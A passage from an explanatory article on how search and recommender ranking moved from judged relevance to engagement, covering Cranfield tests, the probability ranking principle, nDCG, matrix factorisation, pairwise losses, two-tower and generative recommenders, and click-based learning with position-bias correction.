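# From search to recommendation: how ranking moved from relevance to engagement and persuasion

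## What do search and recommendation have in common?

A search engine takes a query from a user and returns a list of documents, best first. A recommender system selects and orders items for a user, usually without a query. These items might be the videos on a home page, the posts in a social media feed, or the products a shop suggests beside the one on screen. Both are ranking systems and share many methods, but they have mostly had different goals. For decades, search researchers tried to order documents by how well people judged them to answer a query. Large feeds order posts and videos mainly by predictions of what a user will click on, comment on or keep watching.

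Search, known academically as information retrieval, is the older field. *Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) traces the roots of information retrieval to the 1950s and the foundations of modern recommender systems to the 1990s.

### The ranking task

Stripped of detail, the job is the same in both fields. There is a person, a situation and a collection far too large to look through, and the system has to put a few items in order. Castells and Jannach write this as a function. Let U be the set of users, I the set of items and C the set of possible contexts, such as the time of year or the user's location. A utility function

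f : U × I × C → R

gives every combination of user, item and context a value on an ordered scale R. The system estimates those values and shows the N items that score highest. Search fits the scheme if the query counts as part of the context. Castells and Jannach also describe the relation from the other side: recommendation is retrieval with an implicit query, which the system has to work out from the user's profile and circumstances.

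The formula does not define "utility", so whoever uses it has to choose a measure. GroupLens, a news recommender from 1994, used the rating a reader would probably give an article. A shop could use its expected profit. Search researchers chose relevance early on.

### Relevance and the Cranfield tests

Relevance is how well an item answers the information need behind a query. The usual way of measuring it comes from Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, who wanted to settle a dispute among librarians over how best to index technical reports.

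Judging relevance looked hopeless at first. Cleverdon (1991), in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, recalled an earlier comparison in which two groups each indexed some 15,000 documents, ran searches and then met to discuss the results. They could not agree on which documents were relevant, and at the end of the second day they were still arguing about what the first question meant. Cleverdon avoided this problem in the first Cranfield test by basing each of 1,200 questions on one known paper in a collection of 18,000 and counting a search as successful if it found that paper. All four indexing systems scored between 74 and 82 per cent. Critics disliked the artificial questions, and Robertson (2008), in *On the history of evaluation in IR*, points out that the method also did not measure how much useless material a search returned along with the right paper.

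The second test produced the method that survived. Cleverdon wrote to about 200 researchers who had recently published papers and asked each to state the problem their paper addressed as a question. The works they had cited became a collection of 1,400 documents. Six students spent three months checking the documents against 279 questions and sent any that looked relevant to the person who had asked the question. That person alone decided whether each document was relevant. Cleverdon's team used these fixed judgements to score 29 ways of indexing the same documents, and single words taken straight from the text beat almost all the elaborate schemes.

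Don Swanson of the University of Chicago argued that the way Cleverdon obtained the relevance judgements had influenced the results. Cleverdon answered that two later investigations had used completely new sets of judgements and the comparison between methods had come out the same. This is a good answer to the narrow question of how the methods compare, even if each judgement is only one person's opinion. People can disagree about particular documents and still agree on which system is better, and the tests only needed them to agree about the systems.

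The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992, applied the method to much larger collections. Its assessors, many of them retired news analysts, could no longer read every document, so they judged a pool of the top-ranked documents from all the competing systems. The lecture notes *Test Collections* give TREC's working definition: a document is relevant if somebody writing a report on the subject would use anything in it. This deliberately simple definition sets a low bar. The same notes list the assumptions of the original Cranfield design, including that relevance amounts to similarity of topic and that the user's need does not change during the search.

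Judged relevance was therefore already a proxy, a measurable substitute for the quantity that matters. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Ellen Voorhees, who ran TREC for many years, distinguishes how good the rankings are from how satisfied the user is. Laboratory tests measure only ranking quality. Voorhees defends them because techniques that did well in the laboratory have repeatedly improved working systems.

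### The probability ranking principle

A search engine cannot know in advance which documents a person would call relevant. It can only estimate. The standard rule for using such estimates is the probability ranking principle, which Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, analysed: rank documents in order of their probability of relevance to the user. For a query q, document d goes above document d′ whenever

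P(relevant | d, q) > P(relevant | d′, q).

To see why this ranking is optimal, suppose a user reads the first k results. The expected number of relevant documents among them is the sum of their probabilities of relevance, which is largest when they are the k most probable documents. This holds for every k, so the same ordering is best however far the user reads. The idea is older than the 1977 paper. According to van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval*, Robertson credited it to William Cooper, and M. E. Maron had claimed in 1964 that such a ranking was optimal.

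Cooper also came to doubt the principle of ranking documents by their probability of relevance, and Robertson traced the problem to treating each document independently of the rest. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who type "jaguar" want the car and 40 per cent want the animal. Every good page about the car then has a probability of 0.6, and every good page about the animal 0.4. The principle fills the first screen with pages about the car, so the people who want the animal find nothing there, even though the expected number of relevant documents is as high as it can be. A feed that shows ten near-identical clips in a row has the same defect.

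Documents also vary in how relevant they are, which is different from how likely they are to be relevant. In *Ranking in Principle*, Robertson and Belkin (1978) tried to combine degree and probability of relevance in one rule and concluded that no single rule would work. The only general solution they could see was to examine how every possible ranking would affect the user.

### Precision and nDCG

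Researchers use the judges' assessments to score the system. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system retrieved. Since few people look past the first page of web results, researchers often report precision at k, which covers only the top k results.

Precision ignores both order within the top k and degree of relevance. Järvelin and Kekäläinen, in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (2002), proposed a measure that handles both, normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. Judges grade each document, here from 0 to 3. From the second result on, the researcher divides the grade by the base-2 logarithm of the rank, so that a good document counts for less the further down it sits. The sum of these values is the discounted cumulative gain (DCG). Dividing it by the sum for the best possible ordering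 gives a score between 0 and 1. Their example is a list of ten results:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Discounted gain | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0 |

Seven of the ten documents have a grade above zero, so precision at 10 is 0.7. The discounted gains add up to 9.61. A perfect ordering of everything relevant in the collection would reach 11.83, so nDCG is 9.61 / 11.83, or about 0.81. Swapping the first and last results leaves precision at 10 unchanged but lowers nDCG to about 0.63, because the user now sees a useless document first.

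The textbook section *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* uses another common version of the formula, which replaces the grade with 2^grade − 1 and divides by the logarithm of one plus the rank. A top grade of 3 counts seven times as much as a grade of 1, instead of three times, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### Two sides of the same coin

Before "recommender system" became the usual term, researchers spoke of information filtering, in which software compared incoming news or email with a person's stored profile and picked out what suited it or discarded what did not. Belkin and Croft (1992), in *Information filtering and information retrieval*, concluded that filtering and retrieval were "two sides of the same coin" rather than separate problems.

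Belkin and Croft compare retrieval and filtering part by part. In retrieval, a person expresses a need as a query. The system compares the query with compact representations of the documents and returns the best matches, and the person's reaction can then improve the query. In filtering, a profile replaces the query and the other parts stay the same. They showed that one probabilistic model could cover both. A search engine compares one query with many documents, while a filter compares one new document with perhaps thousands of profiles, but both estimate the probability that a given item satisfies a given need. If items arrive in batches, filtering becomes a minor variation of ranked retrieval.

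They also listed three differences between retrieval and filtering. Retrieval serves a one-time goal in a single search, while filtering serves long-term interests over many sessions. Retrieval selects from a fairly static, organised collection, while filtering distributes items from a moving stream, where timeliness often matters most. Finally, retrieval researchers had always treated the query as an imperfect statement of the user's need, but filtering researchers assumed that a profile could state it correctly.

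The argument has held up well on the machinery but is weaker on goals. Belkin and Croft call the underlying goals of the two fields essentially equivalent, since both get information to people who need it. Yet they also describe users of filtering systems who want to be entertained at home and whose motivation "cannot always be assumed", and they concede that recreational television poses special problems. Somebody who wants to be entertained is not missing a particular piece of information, so it is hard to say what document would meet the need, or who could judge that it had.

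### What a feed lacks

A query is the user's own statement of need, even if a poor one, and a judge who reads it can say whether a document is on topic. A feed usually has no such statement. Most systems now infer interests from behaviour instead of relying on users to supply accurate profiles. Castells and Jannach note that this evidence can be thin. A typical data set records that a user viewed or bought an item, and leaves a blank otherwise. A purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the item, and a blank may mean that the user disliked it or only that they never saw it.

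A search also ends naturally when the user finds the answer or gives up. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Framework for Recommender Systems and Search Engines* (Zhai, 2021) models search and recommendation as a cooperative game in which user and system take turns. The framework's overall aim is to deliver useful information with little user effort and little system cost. But when the paper describes the two games separately, the search user wants to finish a task with minimum effort, and the system's aim is to help. In the recommendation game, the system's aim is to recommend interesting items at minimum system cost, with no mention of the user's task or effort.

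The difference also appears in how success is measured. Zhai shows that precision is a ratio of reward to effort for a simulated user, who gains one point for each relevant document and spends one unit of effort on each document examined. A feed that aims at viewing time counts the time spent looking as the reward. The two fields overlap, since people search for entertainment such as music videos, and a shopper may buy a recommended kettle and leave. But a social feed has no point at which the user's need is met, so the system gets no signal to stop.

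### Technique, signal and objective

Arguments about "the algorithm" tend to run together three things that can vary separately.

The technique is the procedure that turns a user and an item into a score. One common choice is to represent each as an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that good matches are close together, then multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The training signal is the evidence the system learns from. It can be explicit feedback, which users give when asked, such as a star rating, or implicit feedback, inferred from behaviour such as a click or a completed video. In search, it was traditionally a judge's grade. The ranking objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune the system to maximize, such as nDCG, revenue, or watch time, the minutes a user spends viewing recommended videos.

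Two companies could run the same video site with the same scoring code and still rank its videos differently. One might train the code on star ratings and tune it for the average rating of the top ten videos, while the other trains it on viewing records and tunes it for total minutes watched. A short tutorial that viewers love might top the first list and sit far down the second. The signal a system learns from can also differ from the objective it is tuned for. For example, a search engine can learn from clicks while its engineers accept or reject each change based on judges' grades.

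The objective in the probability ranking principle is easy to change. If "clicked" replaces "relevant" in the formula, and a user and context replace the query, the rule is to rank items by P(click | item, user, context). The same proof then shows that this ranking gives the largest expected number of clicks, with the same weakness about near-duplicates.

Engagement is measured user activity, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Platforms can easily count it for every user within seconds. User welfare is how well off a user is, by that user's own considered judgement unless another standard is stated. Platforms can't log it directly. Someone who watches a lecture to the end because it is useful can leave the same record of viewing time as someone who watches an equally long argument to the end and regrets it. To tell them apart, a platform would have to ask them, much as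 Cleverdon did when he sent the documents back to the people who had posed the questions.

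## Which search techniques do recommenders reuse?

Recommender systems reuse search techniques at almost every step, usually with the user in place of the query. Some techniques were borrowed directly, while in other cases researchers in the two fields arrived at the same formula and applied it to different data. Recommendation's main addition was collaborative filtering, which chooses items for one person based on other people's behaviour and needs no information about what the items contain.

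### Word vectors and user profiles

*A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing* (Salton, Wong and Yang, 1975) represents each document as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every term in the vocabulary. A query gets a vector too, as if it were a very short document. The search engine returns the documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's.

Some terms reveal much more about a document than others. The usual way to weight them is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

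weight of term t in document d = TF(t, d) × log(N / n)

TF(t, d) measures how often the term occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the term. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of zero, because log(N/n) is log(1), which is 0. For a word that appears in only 10, log(N/n) is log(100), which is 2 in base 10. Salton's group used a slightly different formula for the same idea and reported that it raised precision by about 14 per cent over plain term counts, averaged over ten levels of recall.

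The standard measure of direction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors stops long documents from scoring higher just because they contain more words. Two documents with no terms in common score 0, and two with the same terms in the same proportions score 1.

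Salton and colleagues noted that their method applies to anything with a weighted list of properties. Content-based filtering applies it to a person's interests. Lops, de Gemmis and Semeraro describe three steps in *Content-based Recommender Systems*. The system turns each item's description into a term vector. It then combines the vectors of items the user liked and disliked into a profile, using relevance feedback, which search engines use to improve a query after the user marks some results as good or bad. Finally, it ranks new items by their cosine similarity to the profile.

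Suppose a reader's profile has a weight of 0.8 for "cycling" and 0.6 for "politics". An article that mentions only cycling scores 0.8, one that mentions only politics scores 0.6, and one on the politics of cycle lanes, with equal weights for both words, scores 0.99. Real profiles have more terms. The news service YourNews kept the 100 top-weighted terms from the articles a user had viewed on each topic, plus a short-term profile from the 20 most recent.

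Content-based filters also inherit the weaknesses of word matching. Lops and colleagues give the example of a user who likes "French impressionism" but never hears about a Monet exhibition because the listing doesn't contain those words. A user who has rated only Stanley Kubrick's films will get recommendations for more of his films. Word counts also explain very little about why a joke is funny.

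### Latent factors

Search researchers had their own version of the Monet problem. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, cite evidence that two people choose the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20 per cent of the time. Their remedy, latent semantic indexing, starts from a large table X with a row for every term and a column for every document. A standard piece of linear algebra, singular value decomposition (SVD), then approximates the table as a product of three smaller ones:

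X ≈ T S Dᵀ

T holds about 100 numbers for each term, D holds about 100 for each document, and S holds a weight for each dimension. Because 100 numbers cannot record every occurrence of every word, the approximation keeps only the strongest patterns. Suppose "access" and "retrieval" each occur in 100 documents, and 95 of the documents with "access" also contain "retrieval". The approximation places the two words close together, so a search for "retrieval" can find a document that contains "access" but not "retrieval". To run a search, the system places the query at the average position of its terms and returns the documents nearby.

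The same idea became famous in recommendation through the Netflix Prize, a competition that ran from 2006 to 2009. Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own software. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the method behind most of their prize-winning entries and say that it is closely related to the SVD of information retrieval. The table now has users and films instead of terms and documents. Each film i gets a short vector q_i and each user u a vector p_u, and the predicted rating is

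r̂_ui = μ + b_i + b_u + q_i · p_u

where μ is the average of all ratings, b_i is how far the film sits above or below that average, and b_u is how generous the user is. In their example the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more, and a critical user called Joe tends to give 0.3 less. That makes 3.9 before the last term, which adjusts for whether Joe's particular tastes suit this particular film.

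One difference needed new work. A table of words and documents has a number in every cell, even if most are zero. Most cells in a ratings table are blank because the customer has never rated the film, and ordinary SVD is undefined for a table with blanks. Filling them with guesses is expensive and can distort the result. Koren and colleagues instead fit the model to the known ratings only, by minimising

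Σ (r_ui − r̂_ui)² + λ (|q_i|² + |p_u|² + b_i² + b_u²)

The sum runs over the ratings that exist. The λ term penalises large values to keep the model from memorising a few ratings. A common training method loops through the ratings one at a time, computes the error on each, and slightly adjusts the two vectors to reduce it.

### Collaborative filtering

The dimensions that came out of the Netflix data are easy to recognise. One has lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other. Another runs from quirky independent films to formulaic blockbusters. The model found these dimensions purely from who rated what, without plot summaries, cast lists or genre labels.

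Learning from many people's behaviour in this way is called collaborative filtering, a name that Koren and colleagues credit to the developers of Tapestry, the first recommender system. Matrix factorisation is one form of it. An older and simpler form looks for neighbours, meaning users with similar tastes. If Joe likes three films, the system finds other users who liked those three and ranks other films by how many of these users liked them. If all of them liked *Saving Private Ryan* and only two liked *Dune*, it puts *Saving Private Ryan* first and *Dune* next. A variant looks for neighbouring items instead and predicts Joe's rating of a film from his ratings of similar ones. Two films are similar if the same people tend to rate them alike.

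Collaborative filtering doesn't need a description of the item, so the same code can recommend songs, jokes or kettles. It is also generally more accurate than content-based filtering, but it suffers from the cold start problem, which is the lack of data about new users and items. A content-based filter can recommend a news article as soon as it appears, while a purely collaborative one can't recommend it until somebody has read it. This delay is a serious handicap for news, and many systems combine the two methods.

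Collaborative filtering also uses different evidence from a term vector. It scores an item by what similar people did, whereas the cosine between a query and a document crudely reflects the text. The collaborative score would be just as high if those people had all clicked on a misleading headline.

### Learning from pairs

A ranking only has to put items in the right order, so predicting an exact grade or star rating for each item is more than the job requires. RankNet, a search method from Microsoft, learns from order directly. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, explains how. For a given query, take two documents i and j where a judge has given i the better label. The model assigns them scores s_i and s_j and converts the gap into a probability that i belongs above j:

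P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function, written σ(s_i − s_j). Burges also includes a constant that sets how steep the curve is, which is 1 here. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

RankNet loss = ln(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores i one point above j, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it gets the order wrong by one point.

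Implicit feedback contains no bad labels. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009), in *BPR*, point out a trap in the obvious approach of labelling everything a user has not viewed or bought as zero. The items a user has not seen are the ones the system will later need to rank, and a model that fits the training data perfectly would give all of them the same score. Their method, Bayesian personalised ranking, uses pairs instead. If user u has viewed item i but not item j, it assumes that u prefers i, and it chooses the model's parameters Θ to maximise

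Σ ln σ(x_ui − x_uj) − λ|Θ|²

where x_ui is the model's score for user u and item i. The second term again discourages large parameters. Since −ln σ(z) equals ln(1 + e^(−z)), maximising this is the same as minimising

Σ ln(1 + e^(−(x_ui − x_uj))) + λ|Θ|²

Apart from the penalty, this is RankNet's loss with a user in place of the query. Rendle and colleagues derived it differently, from Bayesian statistics, and cite the earlier RankNet paper as a method that learns one ranking for everybody. In their tests, the personalised rankings beat the best result that any single shared ranking could achieve. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) still calls their objective the standard one for implicit feedback.

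The two formulas use very different data, though. RankNet uses pairs of documents that a person has read and compared, while Bayesian personalised ranking assumes that users prefer the items they viewed, even though a user may never have come across item j. That assumption is probably right more often than not, which is enough for the method to work on average, but no individual pair is a real comparison.

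RankNet also treats every pair alike, so it can favour changes that make a list worse for someone reading from the top. In Burges's example, moving the top relevant result down three places and the bottom one up five reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 13 to 11, which RankNet treats as an improvement. RankNet's successor, LambdaRank, multiplies the adjustment for each pair by the change in nDCG that swapping the two documents would cause. Burges adds that engineers can optimise for a different measure by using it in place of nDCG.

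### Embeddings trained on clicks

Latent semantic indexing places queries near documents that use words in similar ways, but it uses no information about which documents are good answers. In *Learning Deep Structured Semantic Models for Web Search using Clickthrough Data* (2013), Huang, He and colleagues added that information from the logs of a commercial search engine.

Their model first breaks every word into groups of three letters. With markers for its start and end, "good" becomes #go, goo, ood and od#. This shrinks a vocabulary of 500,000 words to about 30,000 letter groups and lets the model cope with words it has never seen. A neural network then reduces the query to an embedding of 128 numbers, and does the same for the document's title. The score R(Q, D) is the cosine between the two embeddings. In training, the model sees a query with one document that a user clicked and four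 random ones that the user did not, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(D | Q) = e^(γR(Q, D)) / Σ e^(γR(Q, D′))

The sum runs over all five documents, and γ is a constant that controls how sharply the model separates them. Training raises the probability of the clicked document. With one unclicked document instead of four, the loss reduces to the logistic form in the previous section. *Debiased Pairwise Learning from Positive-Unlabeled Implicit Feedback* (2023) makes this connection for Bayesian personalised ranking.

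By 2013 a search model could learn entirely from clicks, but the team still used human judgement to evaluate theirs. On 16,510 queries with documents that people had graded from 0 to 4, their best model beat the competing methods by 2.5 to 4.3 per cent in nDCG for the top result.

Two years later Xiaodong He, one of the model's creators, helped adapt it to recommendation. *A Multi-View Deep Learning Approach for Cross Domain User Modeling* (Elkahky, Song and He, 2015) replaced the query with a user, described by their web browsing and search history. The network maps users and items into one space, where each user is close to the items that suit them. Engineers call this a two-tower model because one network processes the user, another processes the item, and the system compares the resulting embeddings only at the end.

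Because the towers are separate, an item's embedding doesn't depend on the user, so the system can compute millions of item embeddings in advance. When a user opens the app, the system computes one new embedding and looks for the items closest to it. Checking every item would be slow, so large systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which might sort the items into clusters beforehand and search only the few clusters nearest to the user. This returns results within milliseconds but sometimes misses a good match. The same index works for a search query, because the query and the user are both represented as lists of numbers.

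### From millions of items to one screen

The two-tower model is fast, but it can't easily use facts about a particular combination of user and item, such as how many videos from this channel the user watched last week. A larger model can, but running it on every item would take too long. At a tenth of a millisecond per item, scoring ten million videos one by one would take nearly 17 minutes, while scoring 500 would take a twentieth of a second.

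Large systems therefore work in stages, as web search engines do. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, call their version the "classic two-stage information retrieval dichotomy". The first stage, candidate generation, narrowed YouTube's collection from millions of videos to hundreds, according to the engineering blog Machine Learning at Scale (2024). A system often runs several candidate generators, perhaps one for videos like those the user watched recently and another for what is popular nearby. The second stage, ranking, scores each candidate with a model that uses hundreds of facts about the user and the item, and often combines several weighted predictions. Many systems then re-rank the list as a whole to remove duplicates and apply safety and business rules, and this step can also spread out similar items. Re-ranking is a practical answer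 to the near-duplicate problem that Cooper found in the probability ranking principle.

Engineers judge candidate generation mainly by recall, because the ranker can't recover a video that this stage has discarded. The order of the 500 candidates hardly matters until the ranking stage, when it becomes the main concern.

### Models that generate recommendations

All the methods above score items already in an index. Since about 2023, many researchers have turned to generative recommenders, which generate the next item much as a language model generates the next word. Search researchers had already trained models to answer a query by generating a document's identifier.

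To make this work, engineers give each item a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes that they compute from its content. Similar items share codes, so two cycling videos might have the same first two and differ in the last two. *HASTE* (2026) describes a typical setup with four codes c₁ to c₄, where the model generates them one after another from the user's history h:

P(item | h) = P(c₁ | h) × P(c₂ | h, c₁) × P(c₃ | h, c₁, c₂) × P(c₄ | h, c₁, c₂, c₃)

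If a recommender predicts the four codes in an item's semantic ID with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, the item's probability is their product, 0.02. The system follows several promising code sequences at once to produce a ranked list. With 256 possible values for each code, four codes can identify over four billion items. A new video also has some codes already used for other videos, which eases the cold start problem. The tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) traces semantic IDs back to computer vision and approximate nearest-neighbour search, and adds that Google, Kuaishou and Meta also use them as inputs to conventional rankers.

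The most ambitious version replaces the separate stages with a single model. OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, generates a whole list of recommendations this way. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) puts its running cost at 10.6 per cent of that of the multi-stage system, because it doesn't need to pass and store data between stages. In a live experiment, Yandex Music replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages with one model. *Gryphon-v2* (2026), which describes the experiment, explains that predicting the next item does not capture the finer preferences in the company's ranking objectives, so the engineers trained the new model to imitate the scores of a larger ranker. *UniSGR* (2026) adds a ranking module to its generator to match the candidates to "final business values". These companies deliberately kept the old goal when they replaced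 the older systems.

Elsewhere, recommenders still work in stages. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) finds that generative models are still most often used as candidate generators, and that reinforcement learning, a popular way to improve them, can make them worse at that job. The method rewards the model for producing the item a user really chose next, which tends to move that item up if it was already near the top and down if it was further away. This helps when the model's first few outputs go straight to the user, but hurts when the model has to pass several hundred good candidates to a ranker. The method comes from training models on reasoning problems, where any answer other than the rewarded one is wrong. In recommendation, the user may have liked another item just as much and happened not to pick it. The pairs used in Bayesian personalised ranking have the same weakness. *TGR*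 (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which engineers replace one stage at a time and keep the existing filters for safety, duplicates and business rules.

General language models can also rank. The system gives the model a query or a description of the user's history, along with the candidates' text, and asks for the best order. The model has to process all this text, so the method suits a short list better than a large collection. General training covers a lot about films and products but not how one shop's customers behave, so researchers train the models further on recommendation data. *GR-LLMs* (2025) credits a method called S-DPO with first applying direct preference optimisation to recommenders. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers, and its basic loss is again the logistic function of a difference between two scores.

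### One model for search and recommendation

If the methods are so similar, a single model could do both jobs. In 2018 W. Bruce Croft, who had called filtering and retrieval two sides of the same coin 26 years earlier, returned to the idea with a colleague. Zamani and Croft (2018), in *Joint Modeling and Optimization of Search and Recommendation*, trained a search model and a recommendation model together on Amazon product data. The two shared what they learned about the meanings of words in product reviews. Each used the same pairwise logistic loss, once for a query with a relevant and an irrelevant product, and once for a user with a purchased and a random product. The joint loss was the sum:

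total loss = search loss + recommendation loss

Training search and recommendation together improved both tasks in all three product categories tested. For electronics, nDCG rose from 0.283 to 0.388 in search and from 0.143 to 0.197 in recommendation. For phones and accessories, the recommendation model trained alone fitted its training data more closely than the joint model but did worse on purchases it had not seen, so the search data seems to have kept the joint model from memorising.

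The size of the gains is less convincing. The data had no real searches, so Zamani and Croft generated queries from the names of product categories and counted every product in the category as relevant. They also used deliberately simple networks and did not compare them with stronger systems. In the Kindle category, the search model trained alone reached an nDCG of 0.028, which left a lot of room for improvement.

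Semantic IDs make sharing easier because a model can generate the same item codes from either a query or a user's history. But *From Raw IDs to Semantic Planning* (2026) cautions that search and recommendation are not yet fully unified. The obstacle may not be entirely technical. Zamani and Croft justify joint training with Belkin and Croft's old claim that the two fields share a goal, a claim that fits a shop better than a video feed. The joint loss also still has two parts, each with its own labels for what counts as a good result.

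### The same model with different labels

A small example shows how much depends on those labels. Imagine a video site with a very simple scoring model:

score = w₁ × topic match + w₂ × suspense

A user has been looking at videos about fixing a dripping tap. The site has three more to rank, and each has a value from 0 to 3 for how well it matches that topic and for how much suspense it has:

| Video | Topic match | Suspense | Judge's relevance grade | Average minutes watched |
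|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair demonstration | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A plumber's working day | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Home renovation drama | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Training finds the weights that bring the scores as close as possible to the labels. With the judge's grades as labels, the best weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. These give scores of 3, 2 and 1, so the repair demonstration comes first. With minutes watched as labels, the best weights are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2. These give scores of 2, 4 and 6, so the renovation drama comes first.

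The formula, the videos and the training method stayed the same, and both versions fit their labels perfectly. A pairwise loss would give the same two orders, since changing the labels swaps i and j in every pair. In real cases the two orders are rarely exact opposites, because a video that is no use to anyone tends to get both a low grade and little viewing time. They differ most where a short answer is enough.

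YouTube's engineers designed the 2016 ranker to predict expected watch time using weighted logistic regression, a method built on the same S-shaped curve as RankNet. Adrian Colyer (2016) explains in a blog post about the YouTube paper that the training data included how long the user had watched each clicked video.

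## How did clicks and watch time replace judged relevance?

Engineers moved from judged relevance to user behaviour in stages, each time for a practical reason. Search researchers turned to clicks because human judgements were slow and expensive. Recommender systems started with star ratings, but most users rarely gave any, so designers turned to purchases and views. Counting views rewarded misleading titles, so in 2012 YouTube switched to watch time. Web search moved less far from human judgement. Google trains on an enormous record of clicks but still uses human raters to measure the quality of its results.

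### Learning from clicks

The web is too large for judges to check the way Cleverdon's students checked their small collection, and searchers are rarely willing to give feedback. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims argued that search engines already had much of the information they needed in their log files, which record clicks at almost no cost.

Joachims rejected the simplest way to use clicks, which is to count every clicked document as relevant. He cited data from LASER, a search engine at Carnegie Mellon University, on three ranking methods, each used for about 1,400 queries. The average rank of the clicked links was almost the same for all three, although people who judged the rankings found large differences in quality. Searchers scan the first ten or so links and click on the most promising, even if all of them are poor.

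A click on one link is also evidence about the links around it. In Joachims's example, somebody searches for "support vector machine", a machine-learning method, and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7. If the searcher read from the top down, they saw link 2 and passed over it before choosing link 3, so they probably preferred 3 to 2. By the same reasoning, they preferred link 7 to links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The general rule pairs each clicked link with every unclicked link above it. Here that gives five pairs, none of them from the click on link 1, which has no links above it.

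Joachims then trained a ranking function on such pairs. Each document gets a score w · Φ(q, d), where Φ is a list of facts about how document d matches query q, such as its rank in other search engines or the words that the title shares with the query. Training looks for the weights w that satisfy

w · Φ(q, preferred) > w · Φ(q, skipped)

for as many pairs as possible. This is the same kind of comparison that RankNet makes, but without the judge.

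To test the method, Joachims built a search engine called Striver, which combined results from Google and four rivals, and let about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund use it. After 260 queries with clicks, a blind test compared Striver's learned ranking with Google's. Each user saw one list that mixed the two rankings almost equally from the top down. Users clicked on more links from the learned ranking on 29 queries and more from Google's on 13. The other 46 queries produced a tie or no clicks.

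Part of that win came from fitting the ranking to one small group. The learned weights favoured CiteSeer, an archive of scientific papers, which suits an artificial intelligence department better than the general public. Joachims saw this as an argument for personalised search. The test also used clicks to evaluate a system trained on clicks, although Joachims cites earlier work in which comparisons using such mixed lists agreed with human judges when there were enough queries.

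### Position bias

People also click on a link because it is near the top. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eye movements as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more often.

The first result might have been better, so the team recruited 22 more students and secretly changed the order of the results for some of them. One group saw the top two results swapped. In 36 cases, judges considered the lower of the two more relevant, yet students clicked only the upper one in 10 of them and only the lower one in 7. None of the students suspected manipulation. Another group saw the whole list in reverse, and their clicks moved down the page, from an average rank of 2.66 to 4.03. The students were therefore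 reading the results as well as trusting Google's order. They also clicked on less relevant links when the results were worse.

These samples are small, but the team also checked the preference pairs against human judgement. In the first phase, pairs extracted by Joachims's rule agreed with a judge 80.8 per cent of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5 per cent of the time. Clicks can therefore replace a judge fairly well if they are used only to decide which of two results is better.

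The pairs have a different weakness. Each one is evidence for moving a lower result above a higher one, because a click on the top link produces no pair. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out that a system trained on these pairs tends to reverse the existing order unless engineers add other rules.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

The 2016 paper's remedy is inverse-propensity weighting, a technique from statistics. In the simplest version, a user clicks on a result if they see it and find it relevant:

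P(click at rank r) = p_r × P(relevant)

The propensity p_r is the probability that a user looks at rank r. Counting each click at rank r as 1/p_r clicks cancels the effect of position, since p_r × P(relevant) × 1/p_r equals P(relevant).

Suppose 1,000 people run the same search and p_r is 1/r, as in the paper's main simulations. Everyone looks at the first result but only a tenth of them look at the tenth:

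| Result | Rank | Users who would find it relevant | Users who see it | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30% | 1,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| B | 10 | 60% | 100 | 60 | 10 | 600 |

A gets five times as many raw clicks as B, but the weighted clicks correctly show that B is relevant to twice as many people as A.

Engineers can estimate the propensities by occasionally swapping the top result with one further down. If a document gets a fifth as many clicks at rank 8 as at rank 1, users are about a fifth as likely to look there. Joachims and colleagues did this for a week on a working search engine for scientific articles, then trained a new ranking on 21 days of clicks. The new ranking beat the engine's hand-tuned one in a live comparison. In simulations, a system that ignored position bias eventually stopped improving even when it received more clicks, because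 the added clicks had the same bias.

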